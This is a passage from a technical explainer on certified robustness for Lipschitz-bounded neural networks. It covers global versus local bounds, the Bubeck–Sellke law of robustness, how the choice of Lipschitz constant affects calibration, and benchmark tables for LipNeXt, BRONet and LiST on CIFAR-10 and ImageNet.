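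In practice, training with global bounds has beaten at least one method that uses local ones. Leino and colleagues compared their networks with BCP, a 2020 method that trains and certifies with local Lipschitz bounds. All the radii are Euclidean:

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy, global (%) | Accuracy, local (%) | Certified, global (%) | Certified, local (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 93.4 | 95.7 | 84.7 |
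| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 92.4 | 62.8 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 20.1 |

Part of the global method's advantage over BCP comes from activation functions that sort their inputs, which BCP's analysis does not support. With ReLUs, the global method still matched or beat BCP. A newer local method might do better, and the comparison covers only the Euclidean norm. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying layer norms gives a loose bound in the maximum norm, where other kinds of bound have worked well.

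Local certificates could still help a network after global training. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues' bound of 15.8 certified 58.4% of images. The search mentioned earlier found a slope of 11.0, so no valid global bound can be lower, and a bound of 11.0 would certify about 64%. PGD found no violations for 69.2% of the images, so even perfect local verification could certify at most 69.2%. For this network, a tighter global bound could therefore add up to about 6 percentage points, and exact local verification up to about 11.

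Underfitting used to be another problem. Huster and colleagues found that their certificates were about as weak on training data as on new data, and that adding layers helped little. Prach and Lampert's later network did far better on training images than on test images, so its main problem was generalizing to new data.

### How large must a smooth network be?

Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. If it has p parameters and closely fits n training points in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

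√(nd / p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely it fits the noise. The law has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict, and the network's average squared error on the training data is below the noise level. It must therefore have memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs have a typical length of about 1, and any function of them with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays much more than L/√d from its average. This property is called *isoperimetry*, and random points on a sphere have it.
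- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the outputs only slightly.

The proof compares the probability that one function fits the data with the number of functions the network can represent. A function fixed before the data are drawn can match the noise in n labels only by chance, and because its outputs barely vary, the probability is roughly e^(−nd/L²). Training can choose among many functions, but p parameters allow only about e^p that are meaningfully different. For any of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

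CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 values per image, so nd is about 154 million. If the assumptions held, a network with 1.54 million parameters that fitted noisy labels would need a Lipschitz constant of order 10. Reducing this to order 1 would take 100 times as many parameters. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about n parameters, so requiring smoothness multiplies the number needed by about d.

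The nearest-neighbour construction suggests why nd is the right number. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are about √2 apart, so a function can take the values 1 and −1 at them with a Lipschitz constant of only about 1.4. But it has to store n points with d coordinates each, or nd numbers.

For real images, the required size is very uncertain. If CIFAR-10 effectively has 28 dimensions, as Prach and Lampert estimated, nd is only 1.4 million, and most modern networks are larger. The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, and exceeding the required size does not make a network smooth. Because the law concerns the global constant, it does not rule out a smaller network that is flat around every training point and steep elsewhere. This may be the best theoretical argument for local bounds, because Theorem 3 does not take network size into account.

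### Is a Lipschitz constant of 1 too strict?

Multiplying all scores by the same number leaves every certificate unchanged, so fixing the Lipschitz constant L at 1 should not matter. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues argue in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that this constraint does not reduce accuracy in principle, because the signed distance to any decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function.

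But the choice does affect the usual training loss. Suppose two images with different labels are a distance of 1 apart and L = 1. Their leads add up to at most √2, so if the leads are equal, each is at most 0.71. With two classes, softmax then gives a confidence of at most 67%, even if the network is certain to be right. The loss keeps rewarding larger leads on such images, although the network could make better use of the available slope on images it still gets wrong.

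Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained similar CIFAR-10 networks with different values of L. The table also includes two networks trained with their own method and one trained against PGD without a Lipschitz bound. All radii are Euclidean, and the last column is average confidence minus accuracy:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Withstands AutoAttack at 0.5 (%) | Excess confidence (points) |
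|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 | −23.02 |
| L = 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 | −13.45 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 47.20 | 46.14 | −3.18 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 | 1.48 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 | 5.51 |
| *LiST* | 86.59 | 34.52 | 43.29 | −0.15 |
| *LiST*, offset 3 | 76.93 | 63.06 | 53.04 | 0.11 |
| PGD training | 86.99 | – | 61.88 | 7.63 |

Going from L = 1 to L = 4 improves both accuracy and certified accuracy, so L = 1 was a poor setting for this loss. Above 4, accuracy continues to rise but certified accuracy falls sharply. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by a temperature of ¼ in the loss has the same effect as raising L from 1 to 4. The poor results at L = 1 therefore come from combining it with a fixed temperature of 1, which designers who tune the temperature already avoid.

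*LiST* tunes L automatically. After each pass through the training data, it uses held-out images to find the temperature T that would best match the network's confidence to its accuracy, and then divides L by T. For example, if L is 40 and T is 1.25, which means the network is overconfident, the next L is 32. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and varying its starting value from 0.01 to 10 changed the result by less than 3%.

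Good calibration does not give the best certificates. At the value of L that *LiST* found, certified accuracy was only 34.52%, and another table in the paper gives 25.78% for the same setting. To get larger certified radii, the designer still has to choose the offset in the loss. With an offset of 3, certified accuracy rose to 63.06% and the network stayed well calibrated, but accuracy fell by almost 10 points.

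The row for PGD training offers a rare comparison of local training with a global bound at the same norm and radius. The PGD-trained network was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the most robust Lipschitz network in the table, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 9 points higher. Lipschitz networks with about the same accuracy as the PGD-trained network were nearly 20 points less accurate than it under attack. These gaps are large, but the PGD-trained network has no certificates, so a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

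### Accuracy of the largest certified networks

The networks that *LipNeXt* describes are much larger than these. It compares them with BRONet, whose convolutions use the BRO reflections. These are the CIFAR-10 results, again with Euclidean radii:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
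| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The last network comes within about 1.5 points of the 94% that Prach and Lampert's standard network reached, although the standard network was trained without generated images. The gap in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 has therefore nearly closed, but closing it took a much larger network and more data. Certified accuracy still drops quickly as the radius grows. Without generated images, quadrupling the number of parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255.

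The cost is still high on ImageNet, where ordinary networks can classify more than 80% of images correctly:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Accuracy (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

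The paper claims a 3-point improvement in certified accuracy at 36/255, but the gain over BRONet with generated images is only half a point. The two LipNeXt rows are for separate networks trained for different radii. Both networks have a global bound and the same number of parameters, but the one trained for the larger radius has 16 points lower ordinary accuracy. Much of the loss in accuracy thus depends on how much robustness the designer wants.

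Larger networks continue to do better on ImageNet. In a test with 400 of its classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 blocks.

The best uncertified CIFAR-10 result is Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Comparing it with the certified 81.7% above doesn't establish which network is more robust, because the two figures cover different sets of perturbations and neither set contains the other. Bartoldson and colleagues allowed every colour value to change by up to 8/255, which can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. The certificate covers a distance of only 0.14, but that allows one value to change by 36/255 if the others stay fixed.

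### When the rule is false for the task

Better training could shrink all of these losses in accuracy, but if the true function lacks the guaranteed property, some error will remain however the network is trained. Suppose the true output falls by Δ between two inputs where a monotonic network must not decrease. The network's error is then at least Δ/2 at one of those inputs. The seasonal curve from the start, x + 0.3 sin(2πx), falls by about 0.19 in the middle of each year, so every monotonic network is wrong by at least 0.09 somewhere in that period. A network with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most LD over a distance D. If the true output changes by a larger amount Δ over that distance, the network's error is at least (Δ − LD)/2 at one end.

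A penalty near training points is less restrictive. The seasonal curve satisfies it at the January measurements, and the network can still learn the decline from later measurements taken in the summer. Even if the penalty also applies at the summer measurements, the prediction loss can outweigh it. A network that is monotonic by construction can't fit the decline, however many summer measurements it is trained on.

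A Lipschitz constant that is too small can make a classifier's probabilities wrong even when its labels are correct. Chiron and colleagues note that it forces the network to be underconfident where the true probabilities change sharply. Suppose the true probability of one of two classes rises from 1% to 99% over a distance of 0.1. A network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 65 to match this. With a constant of 4, a network that puts the boundary in the right place can only raise the probability from 43% to 57% over that distance. Its labels are still correct, but a doctor relying on its probabilities would think clear cases were doubtful.

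The distances between CIFAR-10 images suggest that false rules explain little of the measured accuracy loss at a radius of 36/255. Two images with different labels can both be certified at this radius if they are more than 72/255, or about 0.28, apart. For 95% of images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away. New images could lie closer together, but they would have to be much closer to conflict. Most of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning a robust classifier from limited data.

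A rule that is true everywhere can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a network with one input fits noiseless measurements on a grid with spacing h, and both the network and the true function have Lipschitz constants of at most L. The network's error between measurements is then at most Lh. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a spacing of 0.1 if L = 1, but 0.01 if the smallest bound we know is L = 10. Knowing the smaller bound cuts the number of measurements by a factor of 10 with one input and 1,000 with three.

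Chiron and colleagues cite bounds on the generalisation gap of neural networks that grow like L/√N, where N is the number of training examples. Halving L therefore tightens the bound as much as quadrupling the data. The bound limits only the difference between training and test performance, and a network with too small an L can do equally badly on both. In their experiments, the value of L that gave good calibration fell from 34.66 with 50,000 training images to 5.20 with 1,000. They attribute the drop to a simpler task, but the ten classes and the test images were the same. More likely, a steep network becomes overconfident sooner when it has fewer examples, so good calibration requires a smaller L.
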